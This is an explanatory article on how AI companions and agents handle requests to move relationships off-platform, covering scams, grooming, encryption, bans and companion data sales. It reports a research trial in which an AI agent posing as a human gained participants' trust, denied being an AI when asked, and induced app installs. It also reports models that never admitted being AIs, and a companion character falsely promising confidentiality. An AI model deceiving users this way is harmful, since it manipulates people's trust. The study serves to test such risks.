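# How AI agents and companions should handle moving relationships off-platform

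## What moving off-platform means and who asks for it

People who meet online often go on to talk on another messaging app, by phone, or face to face. AI systems now take part in such moves. Some users ask a chatbot to meet them, some chatbots invite their users, and some AI systems carry contact details from one person to another. Three invented cases show how these situations differ.

Marta has talked to Leo, a character in a companion app, most evenings for a month. She asks for his phone number so she can ring him from the train.

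Harold talks to June, a character in a different app. June writes that she is tired of typing, invites him to dinner on Friday, and gives him a street address.

Priya lets an AI system handle her messages on a dating site and tells it to find her a date for the weekend. The system sends her mobile number to Tom, whom she has never talked to.

In Marta's case the user asks to move off-platform, and in Harold's the AI asks. Priya and Tom, who have an AI as a go-between, are the only pair who could meet in person. Leo and June are AIs, with no phone or home to move the relationship to. Much of what is known about the dangers of moving comes from an older situation, in which one person asks another and no AI is involved.

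### The terms

A platform is the app or site where two parties are talking. Its operator is the company or person that runs it and sets its rules. The operator can usually see what happens there or receive reports about it. Large platforms have trust and safety teams, whose staff use rules and tools to detect, limit and respond to abuse.

An off-platform move takes a relationship out of the place where it began, whether to another app, a phone number, email or a physical meeting. A move that stays online, such as from a dating app to WhatsApp, is a channel switch. Two people who first met in a WhatsApp group and still write to each other there have not moved off-platform, although many others move to WhatsApp from elsewhere.

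An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship or romance. This includes a general-purpose assistant that a lonely user treats as a partner. California's 2025 statute uses a similar definition. According to the law firm Skadden's summary, *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), the statute covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". It excludes chatbots that only do customer service.

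Under the same statute, anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in California is an operator. Unlike a dating app company, which connects two other people, the company behind Leo both runs the platform where Marta talks and supplies the companion she talks to.

An AI agent is an AI system that can act for a person, for example by sending messages or booking a table. Priya's system is an agent because it acts for her in ways that affect other people. One product can be both a companion and an agent.

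### Who can read the conversation

On an ordinary platform, each message goes from the sender to the platform and then to the recipient, so without further protection the platform can read everything its users write (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI*, 2024). A dating site with this access can search messages for known scam scripts or review a conversation after a complaint.

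Once the two people switch channels, the first operator no longer carries their messages and so cannot read them, whatever technology the new channel uses. A second operator now carries the conversation under its own rules, which may be stricter or looser. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a paper about a gaming platform popular with children, gives the difference in moderation standards as one reason requests for outside usernames are a safety concern.

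Often the second operator cannot read the messages either, because the new channel uses end-to-end encryption. Each user's device creates and stores a secret key that neither the operator nor any other user has. The sender's device scrambles each message for one particular recipient, the operator relays it in that form, and the recipient's device uses its key to make it readable again. Ordinary encryption protects a message only between a device and the company's servers, where the company can read it.

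Knodel and colleagues stress that end-to-end encryption must prevent an outsider from learning anything about the content, including what letter a message begins with or whether it contains a given word. A filter on the company's servers therefore can't detect bank details or sexual language. WhatsApp, Signal and Apple's iMessage all encrypt this way by default. Telegram does so only in its "Secret Chats", as the digital rights group Access Now points out, so moving to Telegram doesn't necessarily hide the conversation from the operator.

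Two things remain at least partly visible. The first is metadata, the facts about a message other than its content, such as who sent it and when. *Outside Looking In* (2022), a review of ways to moderate encrypted services, singled out metadata analysis and user reports from the methods it assessed. The second is what happens on the phone itself, where the owner and any software the owner runs can read the text. *Tools to combat online harms* (2025), research commissioned by the British children's charity NSPCC, recommends safety features that run on the phone for encrypted spaces. The phone can blur a nude image, or prompt a child who is about to send personal information, without the messaging company learning what the message contained.

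End-to-end encryption also protects a couple's messages when hackers break into the company, when a government or business partner asks for data, or when a curious employee wants to look. Encryption is a separate matter from moving off-platform. A conversation can be end-to-end encrypted on the platform where it began, and once a conversation moves elsewhere, the first operator can't read it, whether it moves to ordinary email or to Signal.

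### Reports, evidence and bans

After a switch, a victim who wants a platform's help has to work out which one to ask. The dating site can act on the profile but doesn't have the recent messages. The messaging app can act on the phone number or account, but receives the content of the messages only if a participant shares it.

According to WhatsApp's *How to block and report someone*, reporting a person or group sends the company the last five messages from them, along with the user or group ID, the time of sending and the type of message. Meta's *Report a message or conversation on Messenger* says that a report on an encrypted chat forwards recent messages, and that the company reviews up to 30 of them. Five messages are plenty to show a threat or an obscene picture, but they may show very little of a romance-baiting scam, in which a fraudster builds trust over weeks before steering the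 victim into a false investment, or of grooming, in which an adult builds a child's trust to abuse them. In both cases, the last few messages can look affectionate and dull.

The evidence is similarly split. The first platform may hold the profile and the conversation up to the switch, often including the request to switch. Later messages are on the two people's phones and in any backups either person keeps. Blocking someone on WhatsApp leaves the old chat in place, but a distressed user may well delete it, and the other person has good reason to. Modern encrypted systems often also provide deniability, which Knodel and colleagues describe as the inability of anyone, including the recipient, to prove that a particular user wrote a message. Deniability limits only mathematical proof, so police and courts can still use the phones themselves, payment records and witnesses, though this is generally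 harder than using a log on a company's server.

Moving off-platform weakens bans most. If Tom turns out to be a fraudster, the dating site can delete his profile, but he can still message Priya's phone. *Romance Scam Prevention Act* (2025), the US Senate Commerce Committee's report on a bill of that name, explains that a banned person can keep talking to the victim elsewhere, and the victim may never learn that the site considered him a likely fraudster. President Trump signed the bill into law on October 20, 2026. According to Shiel's *New US law requires dating apps to include warnings on romance scams* (2026), it requires dating services to notify users who have been talking with someone the service bans for fraud.

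In the committee's version, the dating service sends the notice within 24 hours, or within three days in some circumstances. The notice gives the banned member's username and the most recent interaction, warns that the member may have been attempting fraud, and tells the recipient not to send money or financial information. It goes by email, text message or other suitable means, so it can reach a person who has moved to WhatsApp and no longer opens the dating app. The New York Legislature's *Limitations on certain contracts involving social referral services* already sets a somewhat narrower rule, under which the service must warn members who answered a message from the banned account. In an estimate the committee printed, the Congressional Budget Office found that most dating services already send such notices to customers everywhere because some states require them.

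A notice of this kind tells the recipient about the ban, but the messages keep coming until she stops them. She also has to connect a username on a site she may have left with a man she now knows by his phone number, and perhaps by another name. The Act covers only dating services, so it doesn't help two people who met in a game or a hobby forum.

### What a physical meeting adds

When two people meet in person, no company carries their conversation anymore, and there is no block button. The possible harms now include assault, and either person may learn where the other lives.

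The standard advice tries to make up for this with precautions that members take themselves. *2019 New York Laws* (New York Legislature, 2019) includes a safety notice prescribed for internet dating services. The notice advises members to tell a friend or relative where they are going and when they will return, never to accept a lift from home, to arrange their own transport, and to meet in a public place with many people around. A friend who knows the plan can raise the alarm, and having their own car gives members a way to leave.

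Meeting in person is the point of a dating site. It is also very good evidence that the other person exists and looks like their photographs, and better evidence than switching to another channel can provide.

### When the other party is an AI

Everything so far assumes that someone exists at the other end, even if the photographs belong to somebody else. With Leo and June, there is no such person. Nobody can come to the station or open the door at June's address, so a user who travels there, as some companion users have done, takes on the risks of the journey for a meeting that cannot happen.

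A channel switch with an AI is possible, but an operator has to set it up. If Leo does have a number that Marta can ring, the company behind the app, the person who wrote the character or a third party may have connected a model to a phone line. Marta's practical question is who runs the new line and under what rules. The app may have an age check, a limit on sexual content or a procedure for users who mention suicide that the phone line lacks, or the operator may have built the same safeguards into both.

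Encryption also protects Marta less than it protects Priya. Priya's WhatsApp messages to Tom travel between two people's phones, while Marta's messages to a companion there go to a machine that a company runs. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, notes in its guide *What is WhatsApp?* that WhatsApp cannot read its users' messages and that users can reach Meta's own chatbot, Meta AI, from inside the app. A message to a chatbot has to reach the model that writes the reply, so the company can read it unless the model runs on the user's phone or the company has built its servers so that it cannot look inside them. Knodel and colleagues recommend that AI features in encrypted apps stay off until the user turns them on, and that messaging providers not advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification if a third party uses the content by default.

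A dating site loses control over Tom when he leaves, but a company that runs a companion both in an app and on a phone line can correct it or switch it off in either place. The operator can therefore, in principle, prevent the companion from making an AI-initiated invitation, which is a proposal by the AI itself to meet or to continue in another channel. No platform can prevent a human from making one.

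One awkward case is a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write the messages from a dating profile. Priya would then be writing to software, but a human would be trying to get her money, so moving the conversation off the platform would be about as risky as moving it to any stranger's phone.

### Four positions and what divides them

One position is that an AI should keep contact on the platform and add friction, such as a warning or a delay, when someone wants to leave, because reports and bans are much less useful elsewhere. The opposing view is that people may take a relationship where they like, and that an AI should help them do so with reasonable care, since moving to a private channel is an ordinary step in getting to know someone. A third position is that an AI should never itself invite a user to meet or switch channels, because it cannot meet anyone in person and its operator may profit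 from the user's attachment. A fourth is that companions may play a role and reach out, because an adult who has knowingly chosen a fiction may want a character who proposes dinner or writes first.

These four answers are to different questions, so someone can want Priya and Tom left alone to exchange numbers and also want June to stop giving out addresses.

The dispute over human contact depends heavily on how well a request to switch channels predicts danger. If most people who ask are harmless, a warning at every request will mostly reach people who do not need it, and they may learn to ignore it. The dispute also depends on whether monitoring and warnings prevent harm, since there is little reason to keep people on a platform whose protections do not work. For companions, the central question is whether users understand that an AI cannot meet them. June's invitation is role-play if Harold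 understands this and deception if he does not, and his understanding may lapse from one day to the next. The fourth question is what an AI owes to each side when it introduces two people or acts for one of them. Priya told her agent to find her a date but did not say it could give out her number, and Tom, who never chose the agent, cannot tell whether she agreed.

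## The case for keeping contact on the platform

Dating companies, police forces, charities and banks all advise people who meet online to keep talking where they met until they know each other better. They have seen many scams in which the victim switched channels within days. Someone who stays on the platform can report the other person to a company that holds the messages, and that company has some chance of noticing the scam first.

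### Who advises staying put

Tinder's *Safety tips* tells members to keep conversations on Tinder while they get to know someone. It explains that Tinder's trust and safety systems check messages there, so people with bad intentions often try to move to text, email, phone or another app immediately. *Safe Dating Advice* from Hinge, which has the same parent company, uses almost the same wording and gives Hinge's message filters as the reason. *Romance Scams* from Bumble, a competitor, lists a quick move off the app among the signs of a scammer and advises members to move off the app only when they feel comfortable.

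Organisations that don't run dating apps give the same advice. Before Valentine's Day 2026, the Australian Federal Police (AFP) advised people to keep chats on the dating platform until they were sure the other person was legitimate. In the AFP's *The 48-hour rom-con*, Detective Superintendent Marie Andersson called an early request to leave the platform a possible "first red flag". Andersson explained that scammers want to get away from the platform's detection systems as soon as they can, and that a victim on a new channel is isolated and easier to manipulate. The title refers to the 48 hours scammers supposedly have to hook someone, a figure Andersson described as anecdotal.

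Crimestoppers, a British crime-reporting charity, gives similar advice in *Could you spot a romance fraudster?* and adds that nobody should feel pressured to hand over a mobile number. RAINN, an American organisation that works against sexual violence, is concerned with more than money. Its *Tips for Safer Dating Online and In Person* (2025) advises people to resist pressure to leave a dating platform too soon, because these platforms usually have protections and reporting tools that other channels lack. Lloyds Bank's *Romance scams* explains that scammers try to move people to a messaging app because they know people can report them on a dating app.

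Not all advice on romance fraud warns about moving to another app. The City of London Police's five precautions in Report Fraud's *Romance fraud costs UK victims £102 million as cases rise sharply* include watching for sudden strong emotion and excuses not to meet, but don't mention changing apps. Ramsey's *Romance fraudsters stole £119.6m in 2025*, in the consumer magazine Which?, lists five signs and also leaves it out. Crime Stoppers Victoria's *The Romance Scam Has Evolved. The Warning Signs Haven't* includes it, but cautions that a request to move is not always a sign of a scam. It also points out that moving reduces the platform's oversight and makes it easier to isolate someone. Staying on the platform can therefore be sensible even if most people who ask to leave are honest, provided that waiting does little harm.

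### How romance-baiting works

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes romance-baiting from the inside. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 5 victims and 145 people who had worked in scam operations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Of those 145, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking whom criminal groups had forced to do the work. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so they aren't a random sample of people in the trade. For safety, the researchers took notes instead of recording the interviews.

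They divide the scam into three stages, called hook, line and sinker.

In the hook, workers contact large numbers of people through dating profiles, social media or texts that look as if they were sent to the wrong number. In the first few conversations, they collect the person's job, city, family background, daily schedule and investment experience. The team drops people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. Workers then encourage the promising ones to move to an encrypted app, supposedly for privacy.

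The line is the long middle stage, in which the worker builds trust over weeks or months. The worker writes every day, shares the victim's interests and tells an invented life story, usually that of an attractive person who has made their own money. One trafficking survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry, a trade chosen because most men wouldn't ask about the details. The worker gradually brings up investing, as friendly advice. Australian police found a script for this work in a scam compound in the Philippines. According to the National Anti-Scam Centre (2025), an Australian government body, it contained a backstory, affectionate language and a daily timeline for up to seven days of conversation.

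In the sinker, the worker hands the victim to a senior specialist, who brings them onto a fake investment site. The site shows early gains and often lets the victim withdraw some real money. The specialist then presses for larger sums. When the victim tries to take the money out, they face invented fees or a frozen account.

The channel switch therefore comes during the hook, before most of the trust-building. The dating platform then can't see the weeks of messages in which the scam becomes recognisable. The request to switch may also help scammers sort their targets. The AFP notes that some people find it premature and break off contact, and a scam team would want to drop those people anyway.

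Keeping contact on the platform can also make a scammer easier to report. Which?'s *Dating app scam warning* describes how "Emma" matched with "James", a British victim, on Tinder and insisted on moving to WhatsApp. He found this suspicious but exchanged numbers, and she then deleted her Tinder account, which left him no live profile there to report. She later persuaded him to buy cryptocurrency and to take out loans for it. He lost £5,928 and was left with £12,298 of debt, though his banks later refunded much of the money.

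For an adult, the early timing is a reason to act when the request is made. James had known Emma only briefly and already had doubts, so he would have lost very little by refusing then, but a few weeks later he was, in his word, "infatuated".

### Gressel and colleagues' trial of an AI scammer

Most of the labour goes into the hook and the line. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, Gressel and colleagues found that 87% worked on those two stages, holding scripted text conversations. The other 13% were upper management, who handled the sinker, money laundering and technical systems. The percentages may differ elsewhere, but interviewees consistently described the same split of work.

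A language model can carry on scripted text conversations. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and asked for a reply, or had the model translate their drafts and make them sound upper-class. None described an AI running the whole line stage alone. Using trafficked workers still cost less than paying for the models, but the researchers expected falling prices to change that.

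A seven-day trial tested whether an AI could build the trust by itself. It enrolled 32 volunteers from the first author's university and connected networks, and 22 finished. Each participant chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. Participants believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent.

Both partners followed a week-long plan that the researchers based on scam playbooks and victims' chats, and kept the conversation platonic. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. The AI agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and OpenAI's GPT-4o mainly for summaries and management. Other software split the agent's long messages into short bursts, added small typing errors, delayed its replies, kept it offline overnight and sent a friendly message if the participant had gone quiet.

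On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless phone app, which stood in for the fake investment site. About 10 of the 22 participants (46%) installed the app for the AI, and 4 (18%) did for the human.

The participants also rated their trust in each partner on questionnaires, and the AI scored higher overall (p = 0.007). Its lead was clearest on emotional trust and feeling of connection. It also scored higher on reliability and on a scale for trust in online settings, but those differences were not statistically significant.

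Participants sent roughly 70 to 80% of their messages to the AI. One asked the agent whether it was using AI to answer, because its replies were so kind. The agent said it was typing between work projects, and the participant believed it. When the researchers revealed at the end that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly picked which one, so the messages had contained clues all week.

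The trial's sample was small, and about six people account for the whole difference in installations. Participants came from university networks and may have been better with technology than typical victims. The human partners had a few hours of training and chatted as part of their jobs, whereas real scam workers have months of practice and face threats if they miss their quotas. A real syndicate might therefore have done better against the AI. The partners also recommended different apps under different pretexts. The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, which some participants may have preferred.

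The setting was also easier than a real scam in some ways. The researchers asked participants to talk every day, while a real target can stop replying after the first message, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending money to a stranger. The results still show that an AI posing as a human can win considerable trust from educated adults within a week, and that some of them will then do what it asks, but these differences mean the results don't predict how many people an AI could scam. The trial also didn't test the much stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI have since released.

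Every conversation in the trial took place on WhatsApp, so the trial can't show whether people would have been safer on a dating app, but it does bear on how long to wait before moving. Bumble tells members to move when they are comfortable, and Tinder, on a newer safety page, suggests sharing a number "when it feels right". A skilled scammer, human or AI, works to create that feeling. The AFP's condition, being sure that the person is legitimate, is harder to meet and protects people better because it depends on checking facts about the person.

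Users also have difficulty checking who they are talking to. Insiders in Gressel and colleagues' study described brief "verification" video calls with a swapped face as routine. A second victim in the Which? article, "Jennie", had a video call with her scammer and later realised it was a 10-to-15-second clip from another call. Asking the other party whether they are an AI doesn't help much either. Gressel and colleagues instructed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to play a human, then put five such questions to them, 20 times each. None of the responses disclosed that they came from an AI.

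### The filters that missed the scam

Another experiment by Gressel and colleagues weakens the case for keeping contact on the platform. They tested three filters that companies offer to developers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. Because they could not ethically send victims' real messages to outside companies, they had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each covering seven days of the hook and line stages. Three human experts reviewed 40% of them for realism.

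None of the filters correctly detected any of the romance-baiting dialogues. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of them, but always by mistake. In one case it classed a friendly joke about the other person's awkwardness as harassment. Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands. In its first weeks, a romance-baiting conversation consists of friendly messages, so a filter that judges one message at a time has nothing to flag.

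If a dating app's own systems worked like these filters, staying on the app during the line stage would do little to help detect fraud. But a dating company can use more than the text of single messages. Bumble, for example, checks photographs, investigates reports from other members and uses tools that look for fraudulent profiles. The experiment didn't test how well such systems work.

Gressel and colleagues recommend tools that follow a conversation over weeks and look for a pattern such as quick intimacy followed by talk of money. A company can run such a tool only if it holds the whole conversation, and moving to another platform splits it between two companies. Members who stay on the platform can also report scammers the filters miss.

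### Grooming and isolation

Adults who groom children also move conversations to other channels. According to *From Vulnerable to Resilient* (2026), a paper on how parents and teenagers think teens should respond to grooming, the adult first befriends the other person and confirms they are the teenager they appear to be. The adult then talks about family, school and interests to become closer. In a further stage, the adult assesses the risk of getting caught, partly by finding out whether the teen is isolated.

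*Characterizing Pedophile Conversations on the Internet using Online Grooming* (2012) uses researcher Rachel O'Connell's older, six-stage account of grooming. The adult often asks the child to delete chat logs, and later asks how much the child trusts him. Sexual talk and attempts to meet can follow. O'Connell stressed that the stages may recur or come in a different order, so a parent who waits for the whole sequence may wait too long. A request for secrecy or deleted messages is reason enough to step in.

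*Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) describes offenders who usually pose as children and may use the same false identity on several services. Once a child trusts them, they often move the conversation to a messaging service they believe is less well monitored.

In romance-baiting, the request to switch platforms usually comes before the trust, so a warning shown at that point will reach most adults while they can still walk away easily. A child may see the same warning after weeks of friendship, when the person asking seems safer than the app. Keeping contact on the platform therefore works for children only if someone also pays attention to what happens before the request.

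Secrecy has a similar function in both crimes. Police Scotland's *Romance fraud* lists requests to keep secrets and requests to move to a different app together among scammers' methods. FBI advice in FOX 5 NY's *FBI warns of romance scams ahead of Valentine's Day* likewise pairs a quick request to leave the app with attempts to cut someone off from friends and family. Together, the switch and the secrecy shut out the company and the friends who might have noticed something. Report Fraud's *Romance fraud* states that the fraud lasts more than a year for almost a third of targets and often damages their relationships with the people who could have helped.

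### What an AI would do on this view

These organisations wrote their advice for people, but it applies fairly directly to AI agents. Suppose Tom asks Priya's agent for her number on the first evening. An agent following this advice would withhold it, tell Priya about the request and offer her a way to continue on the dating site. Some apps make this easy. Bumble, for example, has voice and video calls for members who don't want to give out a number before meeting.

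The agent would also decline to propose an early switch on Priya's behalf. A general-purpose assistant would likewise decline if a user pasted in a new match's messages and asked for a line to get her onto WhatsApp. That user may be shy, or may be one of the scam workers Gressel and colleagues describe, and the assistant usually can't tell which. Refusing will hardly slow down a syndicate, whose workers already have scripts to copy. An honest user loses little, since he can write the line himself or wait a week. The stronger reason to hold back is to protect the person the AI is advising, who may not have thought about what she gives up by leaving the platform.

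A warning should therefore tell Priya that Tom asked to leave the dating site after two messages, that the site won't see what he writes elsewhere, and that he can delete his profile once she has gone. "Be careful online" would give her nothing to act on. The warning could also suggest that she tell a friend about him, because a friend is harder to deceive than someone who is falling in love. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Understand how criminals exploit online relationships and inflict heartache* advises people to talk to someone they trust before they send money or share details with a person they have never met.

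If Priya decides to move anyway, the agent could help her keep a record. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Online Dating and Romance Scams* tells victims to save messages, usernames, phone numbers and payment records, and to report the scammer to the app where they met. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also advises reporting to the app. Most victims start collecting evidence only after they discover the fraud, when the profile may already be gone, as Emma's was. Before the switch, the agent could save Tom's profile, messages and new number, and the time he asked to move. If the dating site later bans him and sends Priya his username, she can match it to his phone number.

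Such a record also stores the private messages of someone who has probably done nothing wrong. Priya should know that it exists and be able to delete it, and the agent should use it only to protect her.

With a child, an AI that followed this view would be stricter. It would not help the child share a username or phone number with someone they know only online. It would encourage the child to tell a trusted adult and to save the messages, particularly if the other person has asked for them to be deleted.

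None of the advice tells adults to stay on the platform forever. The AFP suggests asking for a video call or a meeting in person, and a meeting is the better test of identity now that scammers can fake a face on a call. Priya and Tom can arrange coffee in a public place through the dating site's own messages and exchange numbers afterwards. On this view, an agent can help with all of this while still refusing an early move off the platform.

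### The platform's own interest

Dating companies earn more when members stay, which is a reason to be suspicious of their advice to keep contact on the platform. The Mozilla Foundation describes a 2024 lawsuit alleging that Match Group designed its apps to "retain users forever". A company with that incentive could present a commercial preference as a safety rule, and an AI that repeated the rule would be promoting the company's business.

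Supporters of the advice can answer that a victim who leaves the platform loses the same things whatever the company's motives are. Tinder could not have seen Emma's later messages to James even if it had been a charity. The AFP, Crimestoppers and RAINN also give the advice, and none of them sells dating subscriptions.

An Australian investigation shows how much harder it is to find victims after a conversation leaves the platform. According to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *More than 5000 Australian victims receive text warning over romance scam*, police had to extract evidence from devices they found during an operation against a scam network. The scammers had allegedly met their victims on popular dating apps. Specialists spent hundreds of hours on the analysis, and police identified more than 5,000 Australian phone numbers linked to messages on an end-to-end encrypted service. A dating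 company that bans a scammer can find the people he messaged in its own records, which makes the ban notices in the new US law possible.

This answer justifies waiting only while the other person's identity is in doubt. After Priya has met Tom a few times and knows where he works, the dating site's report button adds very little to her safety, but the company has the same interest in keeping her there. The answer also assumes that the company acts on reports. If it ignores them, a member who stays keeps the evidence but gets little help.

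## The case for letting people take a relationship elsewhere

Dating apps exist so that people can meet, and a couple who get on will sooner or later leave the app. People who defend the freedom to leave think an AI should help two adults exchange phone numbers unless it has a particular reason not to.

### An adult's own decision

Suppose Priya has been writing to Tom for four days and tells her agent to send him her number. She will be the one getting his calls, and she knows how much she likes him and how she has dealt with unwanted callers before. She may also have reasons for leaving that have nothing to do with Tom, such as disliking the app or not wanting to pay for another month. An agent that stalls or asks her to justify herself substitutes its judgement for hers on a matter that mostly concerns her. Philosophers call this paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choice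 for that person's own good.

John Stuart Mill discussed a similar case in *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to step onto a bridge that a bystander knows to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought the bystander could pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and then let him cross. Mill made exceptions for children and for people who are too agitated or absorbed to think clearly.

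Priya's agent will almost never know that Tom is a fraudster, so on Mill's account it may warn her but not stop her. It can tell her once what she gives up by leaving the dating site. If she still says yes, it sends the number. Repeating the warning would give her no new information and would start to feel like pressure.

Supporters of staying on the platform would also give Priya that first warning. The two sides disagree more sharply about the shy user who asks an assistant for a line to get his match onto WhatsApp. People who favor letting users leave think the assistant should write it. The assistant would then also write one for a scam worker who asked, but the match could still refuse.

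The same principle limits what the agent may do on its own. The number is Priya's, so the agent has to ask her before giving it to anyone.

### Why companies want people to stay

The best research on customers who leave a platform comes from freelance marketplaces, where clients hire people for jobs and the site charges a fee. Economists call it disintermediation when the two sides cut out the site and deal directly. According to a survey cited in *Technology and Disintermediation in Online Marketplaces* (Gu, 2021), about 90% of transactions on one of the largest such sites involved disintermediation after the site had matched the two sides.

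Gu and Zhu (2021), in *Trust and Disintermediation*, used a randomized trial on a freelance marketplace to study what happens when users have more reason to trust each other. More trust made clients more likely to hire high-quality freelancers, which earns the site more in fees. Once trust was high enough, however, more clients and freelancers also took their business off the site, which offset the gain in revenue.

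Dating companies face some of the same pressure, because members who have been checked carefully may trust each other sooner and leave sooner. But a client and a freelancer save a fee on every job they arrange privately, perhaps for years, while Priya and Tom pay the dating site no fee for a date. A dating company that relies on subscriptions loses money when a member stops looking for a partner, but much less when two members swap numbers on the fourth day and keep their accounts. So the trial can't show how often daters leave, or whether dating companies try to stop them.

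There is more direct evidence that Match Group, the parent of Tinder and Hinge, misled people to keep them as users. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes how it drew people back with deceptive "someone likes you" notifications. The company is now under a permanent FTC order that restricts deceptive advertising and requires simpler cancellation. A company with that history is a poor judge of when its members should leave, even if its safety advice is right.

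The clients and freelancers in Gu and Zhu's marketplace study left the platform because they trusted each other, whereas romance-baiting scammers ask to leave before there is much trust. The finding therefore applies much more to two people who have got to know each other than to a stranger who asks on the first evening.

### What an operator can read

For some people, the company's access to their messages is the reason to go.

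*Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026) describes a developer reading his users' chats in front of reporters. Noé Campo built the companion app Seewa AI in three weeks and runs it alone from Paris. The app told users that all conversations were encrypted and that what happened with a companion stayed between the two of them. But Campo could open every conversation and uploaded photo, and about a third of the photos were tagged "intimate". He told the reporters that he needed to "encrypt everything asap".

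Campo had also built a system that emails users who have been silent for several days, drawing on their last conversation. His sample message was "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" A user who complained about work to a companion probably didn't expect the complaint to be used in an email meant to bring them back.

Seewa AI had fewer than 400 users, so the case is weak evidence about large companies, but people who run other small platforms have also read users' chats. Minh Luong, who built the companion platform OpenCharacter, told the Bureau that he had read many of his users' chats and found them disturbing. OpenCharacter has 100,000 users, by his count, and he has since sold it to an undisclosed buyer. Rudolf Fancsiki and his wife run a role-play app from Romania and read the content that their system flags. This kind of moderation might catch an abuser, but it requires strangers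 to read some of the users' conversations.

Ma, He and colleagues interviewed 17 adults with current or former AI partners for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026). Eleven worried that their conversations might reach other people, especially people they knew. One man said that some users discover through a companion that they are gay, and asked what would happen if their parents or wife found out.

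People write the same sort of thing to each other on dating sites, where the company can also read it. If Priya and Tom move to Signal, only the two of them can read their messages. The move also creates a privacy risk, because Tom now has her phone number and can keep using it after she loses interest. Which risk matters more depends on what Priya has to hide and from whom, and she knows that better than her agent does.

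### The sale of Character.AI

A company can also sell the chats it holds. Character.AI, a large service where people talk to AI characters, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that its privacy policy still protected their data and that they could export it or delete their accounts. It added that the platform would close if nobody offered to keep it running.

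In November, the company picked a one-day-old firm called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder. According to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026), the draft agreement set a price of $10 million in cash and put no limits on how the buyer could use or pass on the data. The data included private conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors, as well as location-related metadata and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged.

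Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's backer secret. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge refused and the company identified the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Forty-two attorneys general opposed the sale. Character.AI maintained that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

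Character.ai announced on December 2 that Smirks and Pangs had won its bankruptcy auction (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The bid was worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The company says the buyer will keep running the platform and will receive user data, so people keep their characters and chat histories. The sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. The court still has to approve the sale at a hearing on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to close the deal around December 31.

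The exclusion for minors leaves a gap for chats that adult users wrote when they were minors. A 19-year-old has an adult account, so what she told a character at 15 could still go to the buyer. The attorneys general had also objected to the sale of these chats.

Some users had heard much stronger promises from the characters. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a "therapist" character that two consumer groups tested: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The character had no control over what the company did with its records.

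Most users probably want their chats to move with the service, since they would otherwise have lost both. But they had no say in who the buyer would be. If a user switches to another app, the buyer won't get her future messages, but it will still have her old ones unless she also deletes her old account.

### Taking a companion along

Suppose Marta wants to move Leo to another company's app, or to her own computer. Leo consists of the chat history, any memories the app has stored about her, a written description of his character, and the language model that produces his replies. Marta can usually take some of these, but almost never all.

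Chat history is the easiest part of a relationship to move, though not every app lets users export it. In the summer of 2025, Ma and colleagues checked the 14 platforms their participants used. Five let users archive chats inside the app, and four offered a full export. ChatGPT users can download their history, but OpenAI's *How to export your data from the ChatGPT Android app* warns that the file can take seven days to arrive and that the link then works for 24 hours. Pi's *How do I copy, export, or share a conversation safely?* describes a single file with everything in it.

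*You can't rent continuity* (EshAlora, 2026) cites Character.AI's help centre as saying that an export can take three to four weeks. A user who requested one on December 5 and waited the full four weeks would get her file after the sale's planned closing date. She should wait for the file before deleting her account.

Another service may not be able to use the file. Anthropic's *How can I export my Claude data?* states that users cannot import exported chats, even into another personal Claude account. Marta could still give the file to a new model as background, or ask an assistant to write a summary of Leo from it.

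Marta can copy Leo's description if she wrote it herself, but she may never have seen it if another user created him. *All Download Options*, the documentation of a small tool for saving chatbots, notes that people can download any Character.AI character but that its definition and example messages may be hidden. If Leo's are hidden, Marta would have to reconstruct him from his replies. The creator may have hidden the text because it is their own work, and Marta's freedom to leave doesn't obviously include a right to copy it.

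The model stays with the company. Character.AI's models are among the assets in the sale. A different model with the same description and memories will write somewhat differently, and users disagree about whether it is still the same companion. One man in Ma and colleagues' study moved his partner to another platform and spoke of her as the same person. He also kept the old chats, because "that body is still part of her in a way".

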